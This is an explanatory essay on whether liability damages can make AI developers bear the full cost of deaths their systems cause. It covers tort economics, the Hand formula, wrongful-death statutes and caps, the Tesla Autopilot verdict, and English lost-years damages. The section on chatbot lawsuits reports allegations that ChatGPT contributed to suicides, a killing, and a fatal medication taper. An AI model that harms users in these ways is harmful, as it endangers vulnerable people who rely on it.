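# Can liability damages price deaths and catastrophes caused by AI systems?

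## What it would mean for damages to price a death

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another for causing harm. When the harm is a death, the person who lost most cannot receive the money, and lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how large the payment should be and what purpose it serves. This disagreement matters to companies that build artificial intelligence because a developer that expects to pay the full cost of the deaths its system causes has a financial reason to test longer, add safeguards or hold a product back. If it expects to pay less, other people bear part of the risk.

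Courts have begun to hear such cases. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Stempel, 2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes lawsuits that blame OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for self-harm and suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule their daughter followed to taper off her anti-seizure medicine.

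Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, gave the economic case for liability in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A developer's product may injure someone who neither sold nor bought it, which economists call an externality. The product's price does not reflect this risk, so neither buyer nor seller has much reason to consider it. If the developer must pay for the harm, it bears the expected cost and has to take the risk into account. Economists call this internalising the risk. Weil thinks this gives liability an advantage over safety rules, because the company that pays for failures has a reason to find out which precautions make an AI system safe, and nobody in government has to know them in advance.

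### Liability and damages

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Car accidents, medical malpractice and injuries from defective products are common examples. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. If a developer tests a system thoroughly and the system kills someone anyway, the developer owes nothing under negligence but full damages under strict liability.

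Compensatory damages are money to cover the claimant's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. In the United States a claimant generally has to show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, Weil told Filan, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the compensatory award.

The Tesla jury awarded both compensatory and punitive damages: $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. One of their arguments, that excessive punitive awards hold back useful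 innovation, is about deterrence and would apply even if the compensation were correct.

### Compensation and deterrence

A payment after a death can compensate the survivors by replacing the income and support they lost. It can make injurers take proper care, because a firm that expects to pay will act differently beforehand. It can also acknowledge a wrong.

When a car is wrecked, the same sum compensates the owner and gives the injurer the right incentive. *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998), a survey of the economic literature, describes such goods as replaceable, meaning that the owner can buy an equivalent on the market. Paying the market price makes the owner whole and charges the injurer for the cost they imposed.

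The two differ when the victim dies, because no later payment can make the victim whole. Some economists have concluded that full compensation would have to be infinite. David Friedman, whose argument Arlen sets out, argued that the reason is that money has no value to a dead person, not that life has infinite value. Living people regularly accept small risks of death for modest sums, so the risk can be given a finite price before anyone dies. The amount per death is the total that everyone exposed would have wanted for bearing the risk, divided by the expected number of deaths. A court can charge the injurer that amount even though the victim cannot receive it.

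The sum that compensates is usually smaller. Arlen points out that someone with no heirs would not buy life insurance, because they would rather have the money while alive. Their death may cause nobody else a financial loss, yet they lose as much as anyone else who dies at that age. The same is true of many children. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a legal group, announced a negligence suit against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. Few 15-year-olds support a family, so a payment that covered only the relatives' financial loss would be small. In its announcement, the group described families as seeking justice, which is closer to acknowledgement than to compensation. A public finding of fault with a modest award might give a family that acknowledgement, but it would do little to change what a large company spends on safety.

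The right amount depends on whether damages should compensate, deter or do both. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, argued that figures for the value of life are based on preventing deaths, and that lawyers misuse them when they offer them in court as a measure of compensation. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, thought it too simple to leave deterrence entirely to regulators. In their view, tort law should deter as well as compensate, so a system of death claims that deters far too little is failing at part of its purpose. American courts mostly leave out what the dead person lost. Posner and Sunstein estimated that their reforms, which include counting that loss, would at least double the average award.

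Compensation and deterrence do not have to come from the same payment, however. Several economists in Arlen's survey propose "decoupling" them, so that the injurer compensates the relatives and pays the rest of the amount needed for deterrence to the state. Viscusi and Hersch, in *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, would limit compensatory damages to compensation and use punitive damages, where the law allows them, to raise the total to the level that deters. A negligence rule that worked perfectly would deter without any payment. Every injurer would take due care, so nobody would be liable, and the victims of the accidents that still happened would get nothing.

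### The expected-payment test

For a developer's incentives, then, the amount that counts is what it expects to pay, whoever receives the money. Damages internalise a risk when the expected payment equals the expected harm:

chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × sum collected = chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an AI system that advises patients on their medicines has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing someone. If the harm of a death is $10 million, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. *Putting a price tag on a person's life could make America safer* (Vanderbilt University, 2018) gives $10 million as Viscusi's estimate of the value of a statistical life, which is what people together pay to remove small risks that add up to one expected death.

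Now suppose that half of such deaths lead to a successful claim, and that a successful claim collects $4 million. The developer's expected payment is 1/100 × 1/2 × $4 million, or $20,000 a year, which is a fifth of the $100,000 in expected harm. If a safeguard costing $60,000 a year would remove the danger completely, the developer ought to buy it, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. But the safeguard would save the developer only $20,000 a year, so a developer deciding on financial grounds will not buy it.

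The chance of harm appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the award collected should equal the harm divided by the chance of a successful claim. In the example that is $20 million, twice the harm, because half the deaths bring no payment. The correction can be much larger. Arlen cites studies in which fewer than 6% of the victims of medical negligence obtained compensation. At 6%, the award for a $10 million harm would have to be about $167 million.

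Damages can give a firm roughly the right incentives even if some individual awards are wrong. Under strict liability, a firm responds to what it expects to pay, so errors that balance out across cases have little effect on its decisions. Weil made the same point to Filan about juries. Errors that mostly run in one direction do distort incentives, even when the awards are too high. If the developer expected to pay $300,000 a year for a risk with an expected harm of $100,000 a year, it might spend $200,000 on the safeguard, or withdraw a system that does more good than harm.

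### The Hand formula

Under negligence, a court also has to decide how much care was reasonable. The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and sank. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had been away for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

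Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take those precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L, meaning that they cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

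L was easy enough to find for a barge and a load of flour because they have market prices. A death has no market price, so the value a court assigns to it determines how much care the law requires. In the example, a court that values the death at $10 million gets an expected harm of $100,000. That is more than the $60,000 cost of the safeguard, so the court finds a developer without the safeguard negligent. A court that values the death at $4 million gets an expected harm of $40,000, so it finds that the developer acted reasonably in going without the safeguard, and the relatives collect nothing.

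Strict liability gives the same result, except that the firm does the calculation instead of the court. Even if every claim succeeded, awards of $4 million would cost the firm $40,000 a year on average, and it would still decline to spend $60,000. Arlen reports a more general point from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that a court that cannot measure the loss can set neither the right damages nor the right standard of care. Some writers reply that courts can look to the custom of the trade, as Hand suggested they might for barges at night, but someone still has to estimate the harm to know whether a custom is careful enough.

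A negligence rule can make up for low awards. Suppose the medical system carries a further 4 in 100 risk of death that no safeguard can remove, and the court values a death at the full $10 million when setting the standard of care but awards only $4 million. With the safeguard, the developer is not negligent and pays nothing. Without it, the developer might be liable for every death, an expected 5/100 × 1/2 × $4 million, or $100,000, so it buys the safeguard. Robert Cooter made this argument in general form. Arlen notes that it fails if courts hold a careless defendant liable only for the accidents that proper care would have prevented. The expected payment then drops back to $20,000, and the developer does not buy the safeguard.

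Even when negligence liability produces the right safeguard, the remaining 4 in 100 risk represents $400,000 of expected harm a year. The careful developer pays nothing for that harm, so the remaining risk is unpriced under the expected-payment test. The developer therefore has no financial reason to consider whether the system is worth running, or how widely. Strict liability with full damages would give it that reason.

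Firms have also used low figures for a death in their own calculations. Ford used a 1971 estimate of $200,725 per road death to argue that certain safety measures would cost more than the lives they saved were worth. Mother Jones' *What's Your Life Worth?* printed the breakdown, which included $173,300 for lost productivity and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The magazine found nobody at Ford or in government who could explain the $10,000. Viscusi told Vanderbilt University that companies still price a death at what it will cost them in court, which undervalues life "by a huge amount".

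The expected payment can fall short of the expected harm in four ways:

- The court puts too low a value on the death.
- Nobody brings a claim, or the claim fails.
- The defendant does not have enough money to pay the award.
- The harm is so great that no court or claimant remains.

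## Calculating damages for a death

Until 1846, English civil courts awarded no damages for a death. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned with a publican on top, along with his wife, who had run much of the pub's business. He was bruised, and she died in hospital about a month later. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that it could compensate the husband for his bruises and for losing his wife's company, but only up to her death. He held that in a civil court "the death of a human being could not be complained of as an injury". The jury awarded £100.

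The wife's estate could not sue either, because a claim for personal injury died with the injured person. A coach company might therefore owe years of lost earnings for crippling a passenger but nothing for killing one outright. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the US Supreme Court traced the rule to an older English doctrine. A killing was usually a felony, and the Crown took a felon's property, which left relatives nothing to claim.

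Railway accidents made the rule harder to defend. Coroners' juries could already order a deodand, a payment to the Crown based on the value of the object that had caused a death, and by the 1840s they were setting large deodands on locomotives. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, usually called Lord Campbell's Act. The Act let the victim's husband or wife, parents and children claim for their losses from the death if the victim could have sued had they lived. In *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852), the court limited these claims to financial loss and allowed nothing for a widow's grief. New York passed a similar statute in 1847, and every American state now has one.

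### Who can claim

One death can now lead to two claims. A wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and covers what they lost. A survival claim is the dead person's own claim, which the estate carries on. If a patient takes the wrong dose on an AI system's advice and dies after two months in hospital, the estate can claim the hospital bills, two months' lost wages and, in many places, compensation for the patient's pain. If the patient dies at once, the estate has little to claim.

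In England and Wales, the Fatal Accidents Act 1976 covers more relatives than the 1846 Act did. Spouses and civil partners can claim, as can a partner who had lived with the victim for at least two years. Parents, grandparents, children, siblings, aunts, uncles and cousins can also claim, but they have to show that they lost financial support, so most distant relatives get nothing. The executor normally sues on behalf of them all. The Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 lets the estate pursue the victim's own claim, but excludes any income the victim would have earned after the date of death.

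Each American state has its own rules on who can sue for a wrongful death. In California, the spouse or domestic partner and the children can sue. If the victim had no descendants, the people who would inherit without a will, often the parents, can also sue. In Florida, the estate's representative brings a single suit for all the survivors.

The difference between the two claims can affect what a defendant pays. In California, relatives cannot get punitive damages for their own loss, but the estate can seek the punitive damages the victim could have sought. A family suing there has good reason to bring both claims.

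### Lost support

For a victim of working age, the calculation starts with the money the family would have received. Suppose the medical system from the earlier example kills a 40-year-old man who earned $80,000 a year and would have worked for another 27 years. These inputs are illustrative, and in a real case expert witnesses would dispute each one.

The court first subtracts what he would have spent on himself, because his family would never have had that money. If he spent 25% of his income on himself, the family loses $60,000 a year. English courts usually deduct a quarter when the victim leaves a partner and dependent children, and a third when there is only a partner, following *Harris v Empress Motors* (1983).

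Over 27 years the lost support adds up to $1.62 million. The family receives its damages now, however, and can invest them, so the court reduces each future payment to its present value. If investments earn 2% a year after inflation, $58,824 today will grow to $60,000 in one year, and $35,152 today will grow to $60,000 in 27 years. Adding up the present values of all 27 payments gives:

$60,000 × (1 − 1.02⁻²⁷) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $1.24 million

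The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4% the same man's support is worth about $980,000, and at 0.5% about $1.51 million. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel v. Pfeifer* (1983), a case about an injured harbour worker, the US Supreme Court was willing to accept a rate between 1% and 3% after inflation if the trial judge explained the choice. The official rate in England and Wales has been 0.5% since January 2025.

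A fuller calculation would allow for the chance that he would have lost his job, fallen ill or been promoted. It would also include unpaid work. If he looked after the children two days a week, the family can claim the cost of paying someone else to do it. The same principle gives a substantial claim to the family of a parent who had no job.

Because the award depends on income, the price of a death varies from victim to victim. If the man had earned $160,000 and spent the same share on himself, his family would have lost $2.48 million in support. If he had earned $40,000, they would have lost about $620,000. This difference makes sense as compensation, since the first family lost four times as much money, but it is much harder to defend as a deterrent. A developer choosing between two hospitals for a risky trial would expect to pay less for deaths at the one with poorer patients, even though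 the patients at both have as much to lose by dying.

### Grief and companionship

Legislatures disagree about whether to compensate relatives for losing the person as well as the income. New York's statute limits the award to "pecuniary" (financial) loss, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed bills that would have allowed damages for grief in January 2023, December 2023 and December 2024. California juries can award damages for the love, company and guidance that relatives have lost, but judges tell them to leave out grief.

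In England and Wales the sum is fixed, and an order of 2020 set it at £15,120. It goes to the victim's spouse, civil partner or partner of at least two years, or to the parents of an unmarried child under 18, who share it. The court does not ask how close the recipients were to the victim. The victim's adult children and siblings get nothing under this heading.

Many American states leave the amount to the jury and then cap it. Wisconsin allows up to $350,000 for the loss of an adult's companionship and up to $500,000 for a child's. Kansas allows up to $250,000 for all non-financial loss from a death. Colorado raised its general limit to $2.125 million starting in 2025. California has no general cap, but it caps damages for medical negligence. That cap started at $500,000 for a death in 2023 and rises by $50,000 a year until it reaches $1 million. It protects licensed health care providers,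 so a developer whose chatbot gave fatal medical advice would probably struggle to rely on it.

If the law caps damages for grief and lost companionship at $500,000 and the jury awards the full amount, the 40-year-old's family receives about $1.74 million. Most states don't award damages for the dead person's own lost enjoyment of life, so the total includes nothing for it.

Supporters of caps argue that grief has no market price, so without a limit two juries could award very different sums for similar losses, and firms and their insurers could not plan for them. The fixed English award solves that problem, but a company that causes a death pays almost nothing for the family's grief, however careless it was. Alabama's courts, by contrast, read the state's wrongful death statute as allowing only punitive damages, so the award depends on how badly the defendant behaved and not on the victim's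 salary.

### Children and retired people

A cap on damages for grief limits only part of the claim when the victim supported a family, but it can limit almost the whole claim when the victim supported nobody. Suppose the medical AI system kills a ten-year-old, and the funeral costs $15,000. A court is unlikely to count any lost income for the parents, so the award is the funeral bill plus whatever the law allows for the loss of the child.

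| Place | Most the law allows for grief or companionship | Total with a $15,000 funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | $2.125 million | $2.14 million |
| Wisconsin | $500,000 | $515,000 |
| Kansas | $250,000 | $265,000 |
| England and Wales | £15,120 | £15,120 plus the funeral |

The child's comparable award, $515,000, is less than a third of the 40-year-old man's $1.74 million, even though the child lost more years of life.

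Awards for the deaths of retired people vary more. A married man of 75 might have a pension of $30,000 a year that stops when he dies. If he spent half of it on himself and would have lived another ten years, his wife has lost $15,000 a year, worth about $135,000 today. With $500,000 for grief and lost companionship, the award is about $635,000. If he had been a widower whose grown-up children supported themselves, nobody would have lost financial support. In England his children would receive no bereavement award either, and the claim would be limited to funeral costs and whatever his estate could recover for his suffering before he died. If he had looked after his grandchildren every week, the claim would be larger, because the family could ask for the cost of replacing that care.

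We can apply the expected-payment test to these awards, using the same chances of a death and of a successful claim as before. The developer expects to pay 1/100 × 1/2 × $1.74 million, or $8,700 a year, if the victim is the 40-year-old, and about $2,600 a year if the victim is the child. The expected harm, at $10 million a death, is $100,000 a year in both cases. Even if every family sued and won, the expected payments would be $17,400 and $5,150, well below the $60,000 cost of the safeguard.

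### The Tesla verdict

Juries can set damages far above these figures when no cap applies. Naibel Benavides Leon was 22 when the Tesla hit her, and she had no children to support. Florida's wrongful death statute counts anyone under 25 as a minor child, which let her parents claim for their own mental pain and suffering. The jury valued that suffering at a combined $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It valued her boyfriend Dillon Angulo's injuries at $70 million.

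The $129 million total included nothing for lost earnings or other financial losses, as Tesla (2025) stressed in its motion to overturn the verdict. Wisconsin's cap for an adult would have cut the parents' $59 million to $350,000. A developer that sells the same system in both states therefore faces very different damages for the same accident.

Tesla owes its 33% share of the $129 million, about $43 million, because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver, George McGee. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had already settled with the families. His share of the total would have been about $86 million, which few drivers could pay.

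Dividing the fault also weakens the manufacturer's incentive to prevent crashes. If a design change would have prevented the crash, the company would pay the full cost of the change but save only a third of the compensation, so it may decide against the change. Hanson Bridgett points out that a fully driverless truck would have no human driver to take two-thirds of the blame. As systems take over more of the driving, more of the cost of a crash should therefore fall on the companies that make them.

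Tesla's objections to the compensation show how little guidance a court has when it reviews an award for grief or pain. The jury gave $20 million more than the $109 million the claimants' lawyers had asked for. Tesla compared Angulo's $70 million with earlier Florida awards, including one worth $13.5 million in today's money to a plane crash victim who would eventually be unable to walk unaided. It asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to allow Angulo no more than $15 million and to cut the total to $69 million, of which Tesla would pay about $23 million. She left the award as it was. Neither side could use an equivalent of the lost-support formula to show that $15 million or $70 million was right, because none exists.

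Of the $243 million judgment, $200 million is punitive. To award punitive damages, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the judge told it to consider Tesla's financial resources. The punitive award was about 0.02% of the company's value, which Hanson Bridgett put at about $1 trillion.

Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The two sides also agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages, but they disagree about what that agreement means. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla would owe $172 million in total under its own reading. The claimants say the limit is a multiple of the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the judgment at $243 million.

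The company has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The appeal is about liability as well as money. The claimants said that the car should have had three features it lacked:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
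- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that are not there and be hit from behind. One of Florida's tests for a defective product is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to the question in the Hand formula. The claimants also said that Tesla had not properly warned drivers about Autopilot. If the appeals court rules for Tesla on both the design and the warnings, the families will get nothing from the company, regardless of the value placed on the death.

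The trade groups also call large verdicts an "innovation tax", and argue that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if adding one leads a jury to ask why they didn't add more. That could happen if juries often blamed companies for accidents they could not have prevented. But victims subsidize a company that pays nothing for deaths its system helped to cause, and the brief does not estimate which effect is larger.

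Winning a case like this also depends on getting the evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 the trial judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. When the maker of an AI system holds the system's records, families without the money to hire such an expert may lose claims they ought to win. Electrek also describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies making advanced driving systems. The bill failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

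### Claims over chatbots

Most recent death suits against AI developers concern chatbots. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. Some are about deaths and others about injuries that the users survived.

California has assigned many of these suits, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, to one San Francisco judge so that he can handle the pretrial stages together. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes them as arising from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old brought after his suicide. Progress has been slow, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman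 was still appointing the claimants' lead lawyers.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, including the one over the death of Mathias Habib. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Those are not death claims. A penalty paid to a state would not compensate a family, but it would add to what OpenAI expects to pay for unsafe products, much as the deodand once did for railways.

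Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the two deaths led to separate suits. A suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. A federal suit by Soelberg's estate, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. Both include wrongful death and survival claims, along with negligence and strict liability claims, according to the Daily Journal (2026). In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead.

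The case over Adams's death fits the economic argument for liability better. Soelberg used ChatGPT and might have judged some of its risks for himself. The claim over the death of Adams, his mother, does not depend on her having used it, and a person in her position cannot bargain with OpenAI over a risk its product creates.

If a family wins at trial, the calculation for a teenager will look like the one for the ten-year-old, with nearly all the parents' damages compensating them for the loss of their child's company. California has no general cap on these damages, so a jury could choose $500,000 or $50 million. The jury could also assign part of the blame to someone else. If it found the user half at fault in a suicide case, a $10 million award would become $5 million. The parents also have to prove that the chatbot helped cause the death, which is likely to be harder than showing that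 a car hit someone.

Developers can learn less about the price of a death from settlements. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking to one of the chatbots for months. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle her case and several others. The terms are not public, so other developers cannot use them to estimate what a death would cost.

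As of early December 2026, there was no known trial verdict in a suit over a death blamed on a chatbot. The families whose cases KQED described at the start of that month were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible at all. For now, a developer estimating the damages for a death has only the statutes, some secret settlements and a car-crash verdict that an appeals court may overturn to go on.

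## Calculating damages for a shortened life

An injury can shorten a life without ending it at once. Suppose the medical AI system tells a 40-year-old man that the early signs of a cancer are harmless, and by the time a doctor finds the tumour he has five years to live. He can sue now, in his own name, for his treatment, his pain and any wages he loses while he is alive. But he will also lose the wages he would have earned in the 22 years after his death.

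English lawyers call money for this missing income "lost-years damages". The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), which ended a bar of more than four decades on claims by young children.

### Why English courts once gave nothing

In *Oliver v Ashman* (1962), a road accident had left a boy of 20 months with a serious brain injury and cut his life expectancy from about 60 years to about 30. The Court of Appeal held that he could recover nothing for earnings in the 30 lost years. It reasoned that he would not be alive to lose them, and it relied on *Benham v Gambling* (1941), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court.

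*Benham* concerned a different award, for "loss of expectation of life", which covered the lost years themselves and not the income. The claim was made by the estate of a child of two and a half who had died on the day of a road accident. The Lords thought that no sum could measure the happiness a life would have held, so they settled on a low "conventional sum", a standard figure that judges apply without calculating the loss. They cut the child's award from £1,200 to £200. The Lord Chancellor, Viscount Simon, also said that the award should ignore financial gains and losses in the missing years. The Court of Appeal in *Oliver* took his remark to rule out any claim for lost income.

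The rule hurt families when the victim won damages before dying. Mr Pickett, a railway engineering worker, had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and at 53 he had a year to live. If he had died before his case reached judgment, his widow could have claimed the support she lost. But lawyers assumed that she could not sue after his death once he had won damages himself, so nobody could recover most of the wages he lost by dying early, and his employer paid less. In *Pickett v British Rail Engineering* (1980), the House of Lords held that the court in *Oliver* had misread *Benham*, and allowed the claim. Lord Wilberforce treated a man's ability to earn as an asset with a present value, which the injury damages while he is still alive. The Lords also made clear that a claimant with no dependants could recover.

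*Gammell v Wilson* (1982) extended lost-years claims to the estates of people who had died, in that case a boy of 15 and a man of 22. A defendant could then have to pay for the same lost income twice if the heirs and the dependants were different people. Parliament reversed *Gammell* in the Administration of Justice Act 1982, so now only a living claimant can recover lost-years damages. The same Act abolished the award for loss of expectation of life. Courts can still compensate claimants for the distress of knowing they will die early, but a baby with a severe brain injury may never understand this.

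Children's claims remained a problem. In *Croke v Wiseman* (1982), medical negligence had disabled a boy at 21 months and reduced his life expectancy to 40. The Court of Appeal gave him £25,000 for the wages he would have earned up to that age and nothing for the years after it. Lord Justice Griffiths reasoned that lost-years damages were meant to support dependants, and the boy would never have any. Later judges said that *Croke* contradicted *Pickett*, but they had to follow *Croke*. One man with a brain injury from birth did recover for his lost years in 2017, because he had not sued until he was an adult.

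### The Sheffield case

The claimant, anonymised as CCC, suffered a severe brain injury from a lack of oxygen during her birth in February 2015, and the hospital trust admitted negligence. She has cerebral palsy, epilepsy and severe visual impairment, and will always depend on others for her care. The two sides agreed that she would live to 29, and that without the injury she would have gained qualifications, worked to 68 and drawn a pension. They valued her lost earnings up to 29 at £160,000.

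The trial judge awarded her a lump sum of £6,866,615 and £394,940 a year. Her lawyers also wanted £823,506 for the years after age 29, but under *Croke* he could not award anything for those years. He said the right figure would be "substantially lower" anyway. The case went straight to the Supreme Court, which ruled for her by four to one on 18 February 2026. It overruled *Croke* and sent the case back to the trial judge to set the amount.

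Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, held that the damages compensate the claimant for her own loss, so it does not matter whether anyone would have depended on her. Parliament would have to decide whether to treat people without dependants differently. He also rejected the trust's argument that a child's lost earnings are too speculative to value. The trust had itself agreed on a figure for her earnings up to age 29. When a claimant has clearly suffered a substantial loss, the court must make the best estimate it can, and the defendant should not benefit from a lack of evidence caused by its own negligence.

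Lord Stephens added the example of one-year-old identical twins injured so badly in a car crash that neither will ever work, though one will live to 30 and the other to 40. Under *Croke*, only the twin who lives to 40 recovers lost wages for her thirties, so the defendant would pay less to the twin with the worse injury.

Lady Rose dissented. She accepted *Pickett* and agreed that dependants were irrelevant. But she thought that tort law compensates a particular person, and nobody knows what a person injured at birth would have been able to do. The court has to guess from the child's sex, the parents' jobs and the family's social class. In *Gammell*, the evidence about the 15-year-old included his father's "Romany blood" and the boy's work picking fruit and dealing in scrap. She asked whether a court would have had to predict the same career for him if he had been hurt as a baby. She would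 still have allowed wages for the years a child will live, because the child needs money to live on, but that need ends at death. She also gave weight to the cost to the National Health Service.

Her worry about class is serious, because basing awards on parents' jobs makes it cheaper to injure a poor family's child. But it doesn't justify awarding nothing for lost income. If the aim is deterrence, a court could use the national average wage for every child. Some awards would be too high and others too low, but a hospital or developer that expected to pay the average would have roughly the right incentive as far as lost income goes. Uncertainty about what each child would have earned matters much more if the aim is compensation.

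Lord Burrows agreed with the result but hoped that seven judges would reconsider *Pickett* in a later case. He doubted that someone can lose wages after their own death, and quoted a textbook's objection to paying "wages in heaven". He raised the possibility of allowing lost-years damages only when dependants would otherwise lose out, which would leave CCC with nothing for her lost years. The trust had not asked the court to overrule *Pickett*, so the question is still open. In Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court Removes Bar On Lost Years Damages For Young Children* (2026), the barrister Colleen Cumbers expects lawyers to claim lost-years damages routinely in cases of catastrophic injury to children.

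### Working out the sum

The court subtracts living expenses from the after-tax income the claimant would have had each year, then multiplies the result by a number called the multiplier. Multipliers come from the Government Actuary's Department's *Actuarial Tables* (2020), usually called the Ogden tables. For a woman of 29 who would have worked to 68, the multiplier is 34.75 at the 0.5% discount rate in the government's *Personal Injury Discount Rate* guidance. It is lower than the 39 years of work because future income is discounted and she might have died before 68 anyway.

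CCC is 11, so she would receive the money 18 years before the lost years begin. Discounting for those 18 years reduces the multiplier to about 31.77. Suppose she would have earned £30,000 a year after tax and spent half of it on living expenses, which is the share her lawyers used. Her claim would be:

£30,000 × 50% × 31.77 ≈ £476,500

This leaves out her pension, which would add to the total, and any time she would have spent out of work, which would reduce it.

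The result depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with CCC herself. Until January 2025 the discount rate was −0.25%, and at that rate the same claim would have been worth about £629,000. Courts have deducted 50% for the living expenses of one teenager and 75% for another. Lord Burrows expected high deductions for young children, and a 75% deduction would reduce CCC's claim to about £238,000.

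The formula measures surplus income. If CCC would have earned twice as much and spent the same proportion, her lost years would be worth £953,000. If she would have spent everything she earned on ordinary living expenses, those years would be worth nothing, although she would have lost just as many of them. A retired man whose pension only just covers his food and rent could lose ten years of life and have no lost-years claim. Since 1982, English law has had no separate award to fill this gap.

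The same calculation works for the 40-year-old man with five years left. If he can keep working until he dies, he loses 22 years of pay at $80,000 a year. If living expenses take half, the rest is worth about $640,000 today at the same 2% discount rate. His family's claim for those 22 years would be about $960,000, because it deducts only what he would have spent on himself, while a lost-years claim also deducts his share of the rent and heating. If his own judgment stops his family from suing later, the developer pays about a third less for those years because he sued before he died.

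With children, the difference is reversed and much larger, so a developer that considered only the damages it would owe would prefer its mistakes to kill children rather than disable them. If the system's advice kills a ten-year-old in England, the parents can recover £15,120 and the funeral costs. If it leaves the child alive but severely disabled, the developer could owe millions for care and several hundred thousand pounds for the lost years. If the child then dies before judgment, the lost-years claim disappears.

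### American practice

Most American courts measure an injured person's lost earning capacity over the working life expected before the injury, so they include the missing years. They differ on whether to subtract living expenses. With no deduction, the award for the 40-year-old's 22 missing years would be about $1.28 million, twice the English figure. Some states also allow money for lost enjoyment of life.

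### When the injury may have made no difference

Nobody disputed that the hospital had injured CCC, so the court only had to estimate what her life would have been like. English courts estimate future losses in proportion to their chances. To prove causation, however, a claimant has to show that the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so a claimant who shows a 51% chance recovers in full and one who shows a 49% chance gets nothing.

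In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. The resulting delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two. He would probably have died within ten years even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had changed that outcome, and the majority refused to compensate him for the lost chance itself.

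That rule can seem fair for one patient, but it produces large errors when a system makes the same mistake many times. Suppose the medical AI system gives the same wrong reassurance to 1,000 patients like Mr Gregg. With prompt treatment, 580 would have died within ten years, and now 750 will. The mistake causes 170 deaths, and the developer pays for none of them, because each patient would probably have died anyway.

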